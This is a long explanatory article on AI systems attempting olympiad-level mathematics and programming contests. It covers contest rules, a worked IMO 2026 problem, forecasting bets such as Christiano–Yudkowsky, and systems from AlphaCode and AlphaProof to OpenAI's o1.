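# Whether AI will solve the hardest contest problems in mathematics and programming, and what that means for scientific discovery

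## The contests, and the two predictions about them

Competitions in mathematics and programming are timed exams for talented school pupils, university students and, at a few events, anyone good enough to qualify. Their problems require little specialist knowledge but a lot of ingenuity. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use these problems to measure their systems because they are new each year and thousands of gifted people attempt them. The setters of a contest problem already know a solution, and a trained person can find one in hours, whereas an open problem is one that nobody has solved yet.

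In 2025, leaders of AI companies predicted that their systems would soon beat the best humans at contests, and that such systems would go on to discover new knowledge. The first prediction could come true without the second, though people often treat them as one.

### The mathematics contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in Romania in 1959 and is the world championship for secondary-school pupils. Each country may send six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university. On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems without a calculator. Every solution must be a complete written proof and is marked in whole points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), a team's own leaders and a separate group of coordinators first mark each script independently, then meet to agree the score. The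 regulations also call for problems that no other competition has used. This matters for testing AI because language models train on enormous amounts of text, and a model that has already read a solution can recall it instead of solving the problem. Researchers call the presence of test problems in training data "contamination".

About half of the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. According to IMO organisers, the problems are meant to increase in difficulty in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so the hardest problem of each day comes last. The 2026 contest in Shanghai drew 666 contestants in 117 teams, a record, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists the medal cutoffs as 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for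 bronze. At least six contestants scored 42: two Americans, one Briton and three members of the winning team, whose scores appear in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*.

The problems within a paper get much harder from first to last. The team that finished 57th, near the middle of the table, scored 39 of a possible 42 points on Problem 1. Its six members scored just one point in total on each of Problems 3 and 6, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for that team.

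The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is for undergraduates in North America. It takes place on the first Saturday of December in two three-hour sessions and has twelve problems worth ten points each, according to Northwestern University's *Putnam Competition* (2025). Students work alone, without calculators or reference books, and may enter at most four times. The MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) lists 4,335 entrants for December 2025, with a top score of 110 out of 120, an average of about 10 and a median of 2. Two complete solutions typically put a student in the top fifth, according to Rutgers University's *General information about the Putnam Exam*.

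### One olympiad problem worked through

Problem 1 of the 2026 IMO, which Luxembourg proposed, starts with 2,026 whole numbers on a blackboard, all greater than 1 and some perhaps equal. In a move, Confucius picks two numbers m and n from different places, both greater than 1, and replaces them with

gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n) / gcd(m, n).

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor and lcm is the least common multiple. He continues as long as he can. Contestants had to prove (a) that after finitely many moves exactly one number M greater than 1 remains, and (b) that M does not depend on which pairs he chose.

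If the board starts with only 12 and 18, the first move replaces them with their greatest common divisor, 6, and their least common multiple divided by that, 36/6 = 6. The second move turns 6 and 6 into 6 and 1. Confucius then has no second number to pick, so M = 6.

This follows from the prime factorizations 12 = 2² × 3¹ and 18 = 2¹ × 3². The exponents of 2 on the board go from (2, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0), and the exponents of 3 go from (1, 2) to (1, 1) to (1, 0). The greatest common divisor of each pair is 1 at every stage, so the last number must contain one factor of 2 and one factor of 3.

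*IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) gives the general proof in a few lines, using the same approach. Suppose a prime has exponents x and y in the two chosen numbers, with x no larger than y. Its exponent is x in their gcd and y in their lcm, so dividing the lcm by the gcd leaves y − x. Any number that divides both x and y also divides y − x, and any number that divides both x and y − x also divides y. So gcd(x, y − x) = gcd(x, y), and since the move doesn't change the other numbers on the board, the greatest common divisor of all 2,026 exponents stays the same. At the end every number except M is 1, with exponent 0, so the prime's exponent in M equals that divisor, whatever choices Confucius makes.

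M can differ from the greatest common divisor of the starting numbers, although the two are equal for 12 and 18. From 8 and 4, the board goes to 4 and 2, then 2 and 2, then 2 and 1, so M is 2, but the greatest common divisor of 8 and 4 is 4. The exponents of 2 began as 3 and 2, and their greatest common divisor is 1, which is the exponent of 2 in M.

Part (a) is shorter. If m and n share a factor, the move makes the product of all the numbers on the board smaller, which can happen only finitely many times. If they share none, the move produces a 1, which stays on the board for good. A move can never turn both numbers into 1, so at least one number greater than 1 always remains.

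All of this is school mathematics. The work lies in thinking of looking at the exponents, and this was the paper's easiest problem.

### The programming contests

In programming contests, a computer does most of the marking by running each submitted program on test data that contestants cannot see. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the IMO's programming counterpart for school pupils, lasts five hours on each of two days, with three tasks a day worth 100 points each. Setters divide each task into subtasks, such as the same problem with smaller inputs, so a slow or partial method still earns some points. A submission's score on a subtask is its lowest result on any test case. Contestants can make up to 50 submissions per task and keep their best result, so they can see their score and try again, unlike at the IMO.

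In 2025 the IOI had 330 contestants from 84 countries, and gold began at 438.30 points out of 600. The winner scored 591.23, according to Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*, a web page that tracks results. A year later in Tashkent, 425.22 points earned ninth place among 375 contestants, according to SAYS's *4 Malaysians Just Pulled Off A Historic Result* (2026). That score would have missed gold in 2025, so a raw IOI score means little without the standings from the same year.

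In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. The World Finals have ten or more problems. Judges accept or reject each program, with no partial credit. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, then by lowest total time, which is the sum of the minutes from the start of the contest to each accepted solution, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected attempt at that problem. The top four teams win gold medals. At the finals in Baku in September 2025, St. Petersburg State University won with 11 of 12 problems. Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong both solved ten, and Tokyo came second on time, with 1,116 minutes against 1,425. More than half of the 139 teams in the standings kept by CPHOF, a contest archive, solved six or fewer. The next finals, in Dubai, are still named for 2026, but the ICPC now dates them to April 2027.

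AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds its World Tour Finals in Tokyo for professionals and students. For 2026 it invited 24 people, twelve in each of two divisions, based on their results during 2025. The algorithm division resembles the other contests in setting mathematically hard questions with exact answers. Its finalists had seven hours to solve five problems worth between 900 and 2,500 points, and each wrong attempt added five minutes to their time, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*. Two of the five problems went unsolved by the human finalists, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

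The heuristic division has a single problem, such as planning delivery routes, for which nobody expects to find the perfect answer but can always look for a better one. Finalists had ten hours in 2025. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, they had two days in 2026, with a break from ten at night until eight in the morning, and could resubmit every five minutes without penalty. There is no full score, so a result can only be judged against other contestants' results.

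### Ratings

Codeforces, a website that runs frequent programming contests, gives every regular entrant a rating. It builds on the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Take a player rated 2727 against one rated 2469. The exponent is −258/400, or −0.645. Ten to that power is about 0.226, and 1/1.226 is about 0.82, so the stronger player should finish ahead in roughly 82 contests out of 100. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Codeforces treats a contest with thousands of entrants as a great many such pairings, works out the place each person should reach, and raises the ratings of those who do better.

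The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so ratings from different sites can't be compared. AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* lists the top qualifier for the 2026 algorithm final, who competes as "tourist", with a rating of 3797 on AtCoder's own scale. A rating also doesn't show which problems an entrant solved. Someone who solves the easy and medium problems very quickly can reach a high rating without ever solving the last problem in a contest, and the same could be true of an AI model whose rating a company announces.

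### How language models attempt these problems

Most of these systems are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working, trying approaches and checking steps, before they answer. Much of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one (or runs the model's code on tests), and the training makes the kind of working that led to right answers more likely.

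Developers can also use more computation when a model answers, which they call test-time compute. The model may think for longer, or it may make many attempts, with the best one then selected. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said her team had extended the thinking time to hours, with "surprising gains". Her colleague Alex Wei described progress by how long a problem takes a person: a second or two for primary-school sums, about ten minutes for a question in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and 90 minutes for an IMO problem.

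Both methods depend on a verifier, a program or model that judges whether a proposed solution is correct. A numerical answer is trivial to check, but a proof is harder, as Problem 3 of the 2026 IMO shows. Two players, each allowed up to n cuts, cut up a stick and take turns claiming the pieces. Contestants must find how much of the stick the first player can guarantee, and the answer is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). A program that looked only for this formula would give full marks to a lucky guess. It would also pass a popular argument in which the second player keeps halving the longest piece or trimming it to match the next longest, though Chen gives a stick in five pieces on which every version of that strategy fails. Programming tests can also pass incorrect solutions, which is why the IOI's rules forbid contestants to reconstruct the hidden test data and write programs that fit only those cases.

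One solution is to write a formal proof in a language such as Lean, with each step precise enough for a computer to check that it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A proof with a gap fails the check. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement is the intended one, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

### What would count as fulfilment

The first prediction concerns the hardest contest problems, which a contestant can fail and still win a gold medal. One British contestant won gold in 2026 with 29 points: full marks on four problems, but nothing on Problem 3 and one point on Problem 6, the hardest problems of the two days. So the prediction comes true only when a system solves those problems too, or finishes above every human in a contest with no full score. The problems must be new, and the system must work under the same time limit as the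 contestants, be marked as strictly, and get no human help once the clock has started. AtCoder set up almost exactly this test in 2026. It offered an extra 600,000 yen to any human who beat an OpenAI system and came first, but the system won both finals.

For the second prediction to come true, AI has to make a discovery that specialists wanted and did not have, either a correct answer to an open problem or a finding about nature that experiments confirm. The AI has to supply a decisive idea. Finding a forgotten proof in an old journal is useful but doesn't count, and neither does tidying up an argument that a mathematician had already found. Discoveries also vary in importance, from the answer to a minor question that few people had considered to the solution of a problem that had defeated a whole field for a century. A single minor discovery would be weak support for what the company leaders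 had in mind.

The prediction is also about cause, since *such* AI is supposed to make the discoveries. If specialised programs made them without any contest training, success in the contests would have had little predictive value. The prediction therefore depends on transfer, meaning skill at one kind of task carrying over to another. Wei expected transfer because his team had used general-purpose methods on IMO problems, hoping they would also work outside mathematics. But Hsu pointed out that reasoning models had done best where answers were easy to check, and most of what people want help with is harder to check.

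The blackboard problem shows how research differs from a contest. A contestant who reads "prove that M does not depend on the choices" already knows that it doesn't. She also knows that a proof exists, that school methods are enough and that the problem should take her an hour or two. A mathematician who came across the same game by accident would know none of this. She would first have to decide that the game was worth a week of work, and she might then spend that week looking for a counterexample. A natural scientist would need a laboratory as well.

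## First forecasts, bets and systems, 2019 to summer 2024

In September 2019, computer scientists and mathematicians who worked with the proof language Lean proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura of Microsoft, announced it in an online chat thread, *IMO Grand Challenge* (de Moura, 2019). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who won IMO gold in 1987, replied that he had laughed when he first heard the idea that April, because computers were "a million miles" from it. By September he thought a program might solve the occasional problem, since he and others had written up some IMO solutions in Lean and found a few of them very straightforward.

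To avoid arguments about marking, the organisers proposed on the IMO Grand Challenge page that the AI receive each problem as a Lean statement and return a Lean proof. The checker would have to accept the proof within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge spends on a script. The AI would have the same time as the contestants and could use any amount of hardware, but not the internet. Its makers would have to release it as open source before the first day of the contest. There would be no partial credit, so with a gold cutoff of 29, an AI would need five complete solutions at seven points each, while a pupil would need only four and one point on another problem.

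A year later, de Moura said of Lean's own likely score that "we'd probably get a zero", according to Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020). Lean's library of mathematics still had elementary gaps, so some olympiad questions couldn't be stated in it. Generating ideas was a harder problem than filling those gaps. Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, a founder of the challenge, said that people often begin by playing around with a problem and looking for patterns, and nobody knew how to tell a computer to do that. Buzzard suggested a cruder approach, in which the computer generates many thousands of ideas and rejects them until it finds the right one. In a May 2021 chat thread, *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (Rute, 2021), Selsam still hoped to make the challenge "the ImageNet of the 2020s", a reference to the image-recognition test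 that had steered much AI research in the decade before.

### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks for each June through 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of school contest problems with short final answers. At the time, the best models solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and did not expect it to reach 50% until 2025.

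The score in June 2022 was 50.3%. Nearly all of the jump came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The forecasters had given probability distributions, and the true score lay in the far tail. Steinhardt had also been too cautious. He then published his own forecast for June 2023, and the result, 69.6%, fell near the middle of his distribution, at the 41st percentile. He had still missed that future models would improve by training on more data as well as by being larger.

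Those scores exclude results obtained with calculators or code. In August 2023 GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH when it could run programs, but that result didn't count for Steinhardt's question. The exclusion matters because some contest answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and a short script can try them all.

A bigger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and others "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of IMO gold by 2025 and the experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known outcomes, so the experts' lead on AI doesn't show that they were better forecasters in general. The participants weren't pessimistic about all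 technology, either. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was about thirty times too high.

In March 2021 Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, began asking about IMO gold in *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*. The median answer was 2039 late that year, July 2026 by the time 281 people had answered, and April 2026 with 284 answers. The question kept the Grand Challenge's open-source condition, which makes the dates later than they would be for any AI, because a company could win gold with a model it never released.

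### A bet at 8% and 16%

The best-known of these forecasts came from an argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict and sudden jumps were more likely. In November 2021 they looked for a concrete event they disagreed about, and the olympiad was one of the few they found.

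*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a bet with Yudkowsky in which the stake was reputation. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after writing to him. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that. Christiano defined the hardest problem in advance as Problem 6, or as Problem 3 if Problem 6 was geometry or if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra.

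Neither man thought gold likely, but some readers thought both estimates were far too low. One commenter put the chance at 30%. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the probability stood at 58% until another reader bet it down to 40%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would take his side.

He set out the exact terms in 2025, before that year's contest, in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The software, the computers to run it and the choice of settings all had to be in place before the contest. A company could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each and report the best. It could divide its hardware among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule picked the answer. Proofs could be in a formal language or in ordinary prose. People could translate the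 questions into a formal language as long as the translation gave nothing away, so if a question asked for a number, the AI had to find it. The olympiad's time limits applied, and there was no partial credit. The terms no longer included the open-source condition.

The deadline remained ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano meant a system that existed before the July contest. Christiano wrote that he would have said 10% for an attempt on the 2025 problems at any time that year.

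Christiano, who had attended the 2008 IMO, at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate to 8% after looking at past papers and seeing how often four solved problems were enough for gold. He worried that a fairly traditional theorem prover could solve the predictable types: the two opening problems, geometry, inequalities in three variables, equations in whole numbers, and functional equations, which ask for every function that satisfies some identity. He estimated that these would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, each of which tends to need its own trick.

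A commenter who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputedly harder than the IMO, thought Christiano's probabilities for gold and for the hardest problem were too close together. He argued that a program with special routines for geometry and equations might score 35 points on the 2015 paper without being anywhere near able to solve Problem 6, which was combinatorics. He concluded that a narrow program could win gold in a lucky year, and that the hardest problem was a better test of what people wanted to know. Christiano agreed that solving the hardest problem was quite a bit harder than winning gold.

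### How much a win should change anyone's mind

Suppose an onlooker knows nothing about theorem proving and wants to decide whether to trust Christiano's picture of AI or Yudkowsky's. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance Yudkowsky gave the result) / (chance Christiano gave it).

If an AI wins gold, the last factor is 0.16/0.08, or 2. Someone who began at even odds moves to 2 to 1, so their confidence in Yudkowsky rises from 50% to 67%. Someone who began at 9 to 1 for Christiano still favours him by 9 to 2, and their confidence in Yudkowsky rises only from 10% to 18%. Doubling the odds is one "bit" of evidence, since log₂ 2 = 1. This is the "1 bit of epistemic credit" that Christiano promised Yudkowsky for a win.

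If no AI wins gold, the factor is 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91. Confidence in Yudkowsky falls from 50% to 48%, which is about an eighth of a bit of evidence for Christiano. The bet is lopsided because both men expected no gold, so the onlooker would have learned little from four years without one. It is still fair on average, because an onlooker at even odds should expect gold with probability 12%, the mean of the two forecasts, and 0.12 × 67% + 0.88 × 48% is about 50%.

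The two men had given the question a few hours at most, but the arithmetic treats each number as the considered output of a whole worldview. Christiano at first recommended the doubling to readers, then moved it to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way. One commenter would have multiplied the odds by only 1.05. That seems closer to right, because a forecast of 8% or 16% depends on many things besides a theory of how AI progresses, including how low the gold cutoff is that year.

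By the same calculation, gold in 2025 multiplied the odds in favour of the tournament's AI experts over its superforecasters by 8.6/2.3, or 3.7. Christiano's forecast was also better than the superforecasters', although he lost his bet.

### What a gold medal was supposed to mean

The bettors had also written down what they would conclude from the result. Christiano expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to around 40%. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, might go from 30% to 50%. Gold without the hardest problems would change his estimates less, and silver or bronze wouldn't change them at all, since he already gave about a 20% chance to one of those two medals. He also said that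 the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Little money had gone into theorem proving, so a sudden advance there wouldn't show much about areas where many well-funded groups compete.

A second bet came with a more sweeping claim. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the LessWrong user azsantosk (2023) described his bet with Michael Vassar and argued that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. If AI failed to come close, he would conclude that superintelligence was further off and that AI needed a good search algorithm rather than bigger models. He had reached the last stage of selection for Brazil's IMO team but had never solved a Problem 3 or 6 on his own.

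In a comment on that post, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Christiano argued that progress on olympiad problems would carry over to research. He wrote that olympiad problems are significantly easier than research but "just not very far away" from the work scientists must do to be productive. By his account, the hardest research problems take 100 to 1,000 times as long as an olympiad problem, but olympiad problems take people 100 to 1,000 times as long as the questions machines could answer in 2023. He would be surprised if the remaining gap could not be closed with 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, or equivalent improvements in method, plus a serious effort to collect data and feedback for particular research tasks. If gold came as early as 2023, he would expect transformative AI well before 2030.

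Others in the thread thought he was measuring the wrong thing. One wrote that proving a major theorem unaided requires "quite different capabilities" from winning an olympiad, so more time on the same activity would not be enough. Another objection was that AI would soon master mathematics, but that this would not mean much. A program can check each of its proofs with a proof assistant, so it can practise endlessly, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing the board game Go against itself. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. People need general intelligence to be good at Go or mathematics, but a machine may be able to learn either skill without it.

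A former member of South Korea's IMO team added that the length of an exam limits how hard its problems can be, because the intended solution fits on a page. A researcher, unlike a contestant, may also be trying to prove something false. Another participant replied that this only doubles the work, since a machine can look for a proof and a disproof in parallel.

Which view is right depends on how a winning system gets its skill. If it wins by practising in a world where a computer checks every step, the AlphaGo Zero comparison holds and we can infer little about science from a gold medal. If a general language model wins by reasoning in prose, Christiano's scale of hours becomes more plausible. The systems that came closest before the summer of 2024 were all specialised.

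### AlphaCode

DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) introduced AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, in the same month that Christiano posted his bet. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained its language models on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on CodeContests, a collection of contest problems with solutions and tests. To guard against contamination, they used only training problems that were older than the evaluation problems.

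One of the paper's examples is a Codeforces problem called Backspace. Someone types a string of letters, s, but can replace any keystroke with Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen, if there is one. The task is to decide whether they can end up with a second string, t. The program AlphaCode wrote compares the two strings from the right. If the last letters match, it moves one place left in both. If they don't, it drops two letters from s, the one the typist replaces with Backspace and the one that Backspace deletes. When s is "ababa" and t is "bb", the last letters differ, so the program drops two letters from s, leaving "aba". The last letters differ again, so it drops two more, leaving "a", which is too short to match "bb", so the answer is no.

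AlphaCode relied on quantity because it could not reason its way slowly to that idea. For each problem, its models generated a huge number of candidate programs in Python and C++, sometimes millions, and nearly all were wrong.

The system then ran each candidate on the worked examples in the problem statement and discarded any that failed. This was fair, because contestants can see these examples too, but wrong programs could still pass. Backspace comes with four examples, and a program that only checks whether s ends with t passes all four. That program would wrongly reject "abc" and "a", because "abc" does not end with "a", but a typist can get "a" by typing a and b and then pressing Backspace in place of c.

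To choose among the survivors, AlphaCode used a second model to generate more inputs and ran every remaining program on them. The correct outputs for these inputs were unknown, but two programs that agreed on all of them probably used the same method, written differently, so the system grouped them into one cluster. Given "abc" and "a", for example, correct programs for Backspace would answer yes and those that only compare endings would answer no, so they would fall into separate clusters. AlphaCode submitted one program from each of the largest clusters, up to ten in all, on the assumption that correct programs agree with each other while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.

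With ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the unseen problems in CodeContests. Earlier systems had solved about 1–5% on comparable collections, and those figures were overstated, because 30–60% of the programs that passed the older collections' tests were wrong. Li and colleagues cut that share to 4% in CodeContests by adding tests. They also simulated entry to ten recent Codeforces contests, each with over 5,000 participants. AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle, with an estimated rating of 1238.

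That rating also put it in the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months, which seems to contradict a below-average finish. Li and colleagues attribute this to stronger programmers entering more often, which makes the field in any given contest better than the membership as a whole.

The founder of Codeforces compared AlphaCode to a "promising new competitor", according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program-writing systems. But AlphaCode needed a vast number of attempts to solve a third of the problems, so it was a long way from solving the hardest ones. It most clearly showed how useful a verifier that takes little compute can be, since testing its programs on four printed examples was enough to discard almost all of them. AlphaCode 2, a successor built on Google's Gemini model, did much better.

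### AlphaGeometry

Geometry was widely seen as a subject whose problems a machine might solve early. Part of a geometry proof consists of applying routine rules, such as that triangles with equal angles are similar and that similar triangles have proportional sides. A program called a deduction engine can apply such rules repeatedly until it has every fact that follows from the diagram. It gets stuck when the proof needs a point or line that the problem doesn't mention, because there are infinitely many to choose from.

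Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, gave that choice to a language model. The engine first deduces all it can. If the desired conclusion isn't among the results, the language model suggests one extra point and the engine tries again with the larger diagram. This repeats until the proof is complete or time runs out. Suppose the engine has to prove that a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, has equal angles at B and C, but finds nothing to compare. The model suggests D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles match.

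Few human geometry proofs are machine-readable, so the developers made their own training material. They generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce whatever it could, and traced each result back to the parts of the diagram it depended on. When a proof used a point that its conclusion didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful addition. The language model only suggests additions, and the engine makes every deduction, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

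By April 2024 researchers had solved 27 of a set of 30 olympiad geometry problems by combining AlphaGeometry with Wu's method, an older technique that turns a diagram into polynomial equations. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* pointed out that human gold medallists averaged 25.9 on the set, and said Yudkowsky seemed on track to win. But usually only one or two of an IMO's six problems are geometry.

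### AlphaProof

AlphaProof attempted the remaining problems with a method close to the one envisioned in the Grand Challenge. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and treats a Lean proof as a game for one player. The position is a list of statements still to prove, and the player wins when the list is empty. Each move is a line of Lean, and Lean either rejects it or shows what remains to be proved.

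To prove that the square of an even number n is even, a program's first move might be to write n as 2k. It must then show that (2k)² is twice some whole number, and has to name that number. If it names k², Lean requires a proof that (2k)² = 2k², which is false unless k is zero, so this branch fails. If it names 2k², Lean requires a proof that (2k)² = 2(2k²), which a routine for simple algebra can supply. An olympiad proof has many more moves, with a huge choice at each. The language model proposes moves that look promising, and the program mostly searches the branches that seem to be making progress.

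The main obstacle was a shortage of practice problems, because people have written so little mathematics in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the developers trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements. Even a faulty translation was useful, since a false statement can still be disproved. AlphaProof's language model was trained on every proof that Lean accepted, so it could solve slightly harder problems in the next round. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with Lean as the verifier.

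AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It made up variations on each contest problem, proved the ones it could, and learned from those proofs until it could prove the original. Human contestants do something similar when they try small cases first, though they have only an hour or two to do it.

### The 2024 olympiad

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry 2 on that year's IMO problems. Together they solved four of the six with full marks, scoring 28 out of 42, the top of the silver range. Of the 609 contestants, 58 won gold, which required at least 29. Two judges marked the solutions by the olympiad's rules: Timothy Gowers, who has won both IMO gold and the Fields Medal, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems.

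AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds. The problem involves a triangle ABC, the centre I of its inscribed circle and the midpoints of two of its sides, and the task is to prove that two angles add up to 180 degrees. The system added a point E on the line BI such that AEB is a right angle. The midpoint of a right-angled triangle's longest side is equally far from all three corners, so the system could use the midpoint of AB in its proof. The new point also produced several pairs of similar triangles.

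AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest on the paper, which only five contestants had solved. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Christiano and the Romanian juror had expected roughly this pattern, except that they thought a machine would be least likely to solve a paper's hardest problem. AlphaProof solved it but failed on a combinatorics problem that people found easier, so a problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a machine that searches.

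The conditions were also much easier than a contestant's. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand. Apart from the geometry, the solutions took up to three days, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. A reader of the LessWrong discussion *AI achieves silver medal standard* wondered why the company hadn't used its automatic translator on six short questions, and suspected that it wasn't reliable enough. The reader also expected the solving time to fall quickly.

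Gowers was impressed that the program could find a "non-obvious construction", well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) rates the solution to the hard problem less highly, attributing it to brute force. These judgements are compatible, because an idea found by brute force can be just as surprising to a reader. Buzzard had suggested in 2020 that a computer might reach a brilliant idea by rejecting thousands of bad ones. But finding the solution this way makes it weaker evidence about research, where the space of possible ideas is larger and Lean may not have the definitions needed to state the question.

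Epoch AI also calls medals "a fickle metric", and 2024 is a good example. The system's four solutions would have earned gold if the cutoff had been one point lower, but with the actual cutoff and no partial credit, it needed to solve another whole problem. It had also run far over time, so it failed the terms of the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on two counts. Still, it had come close enough to make the old forecasts look badly out of date. The AIMO Prize, whose advisers include Gowers and Terence Tao, had promised $5 million to the first AI to reach gold standard in one of its approved competitions.

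Google DeepMind also tried a system that worked in ordinary language on the 2024 problems, but reported only that it showed great promise. That approach overtook AlphaProof within a year. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold with language models that wrote their proofs in prose, and Christiano conceded. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought Google DeepMind's gold was much more impressive than its silver because a single model had done the work within the time limit, without anyone translating the questions.

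## Reasoning models, company leaders' forecasts and the tests the models failed, September 2024 to June 2025

The language models that overtook AlphaProof descend from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, announced on 12 September 2024. Older chat models could also write out their steps, but they seldom went back to correct mistakes. Users don't see o1's working, which OpenAI calls its chain of thought.

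### How o1 learned to reason

Reinforcement learning taught o1 to catch its own mistakes, split a hard step into easier ones and change approach when stuck, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Programmers don't have to write rules for these behaviors. If the model happens to recheck an earlier line, finds a wrong sign and goes on to the right answer, the training rewards the rechecking along with the other steps, so after enough problems the model rechecks its work routinely.

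OpenAI published little beyond this outline. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that outside observers thought the training had also used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. *o1 a technical primer* describes the result as a search inside the text. o1 drops one approach and starts another as it writes, without the separate program that AlphaProof needs to track the branches of a proof.

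The new training greatly improved results in contest mathematics, and extra attempts at each question added a smaller gain. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions with whole-number answers. On the 2024 papers, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, averaged 1.8 correct answers, and o1 averaged 11.1 with one attempt per question. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 12.5, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 13.9.

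Voting works on the AIME, where it is easy to count how many attempts reached the same number, but not on proofs, because two proofs of a theorem rarely match.

On MATH, the school contest problems on which Steinhardt's forecasters hadn't expected 50% before 2025, o1 scored 94.8%.

### A hand-built strategy at the 2024 IOI

OpenAI gave o1 extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and entered the resulting model, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same conditions as the contestants, including the limit of 50 submissions per problem. Engineers also built a scaffold, a program that calls a model repeatedly and selects from its output. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains how the scaffold worked.

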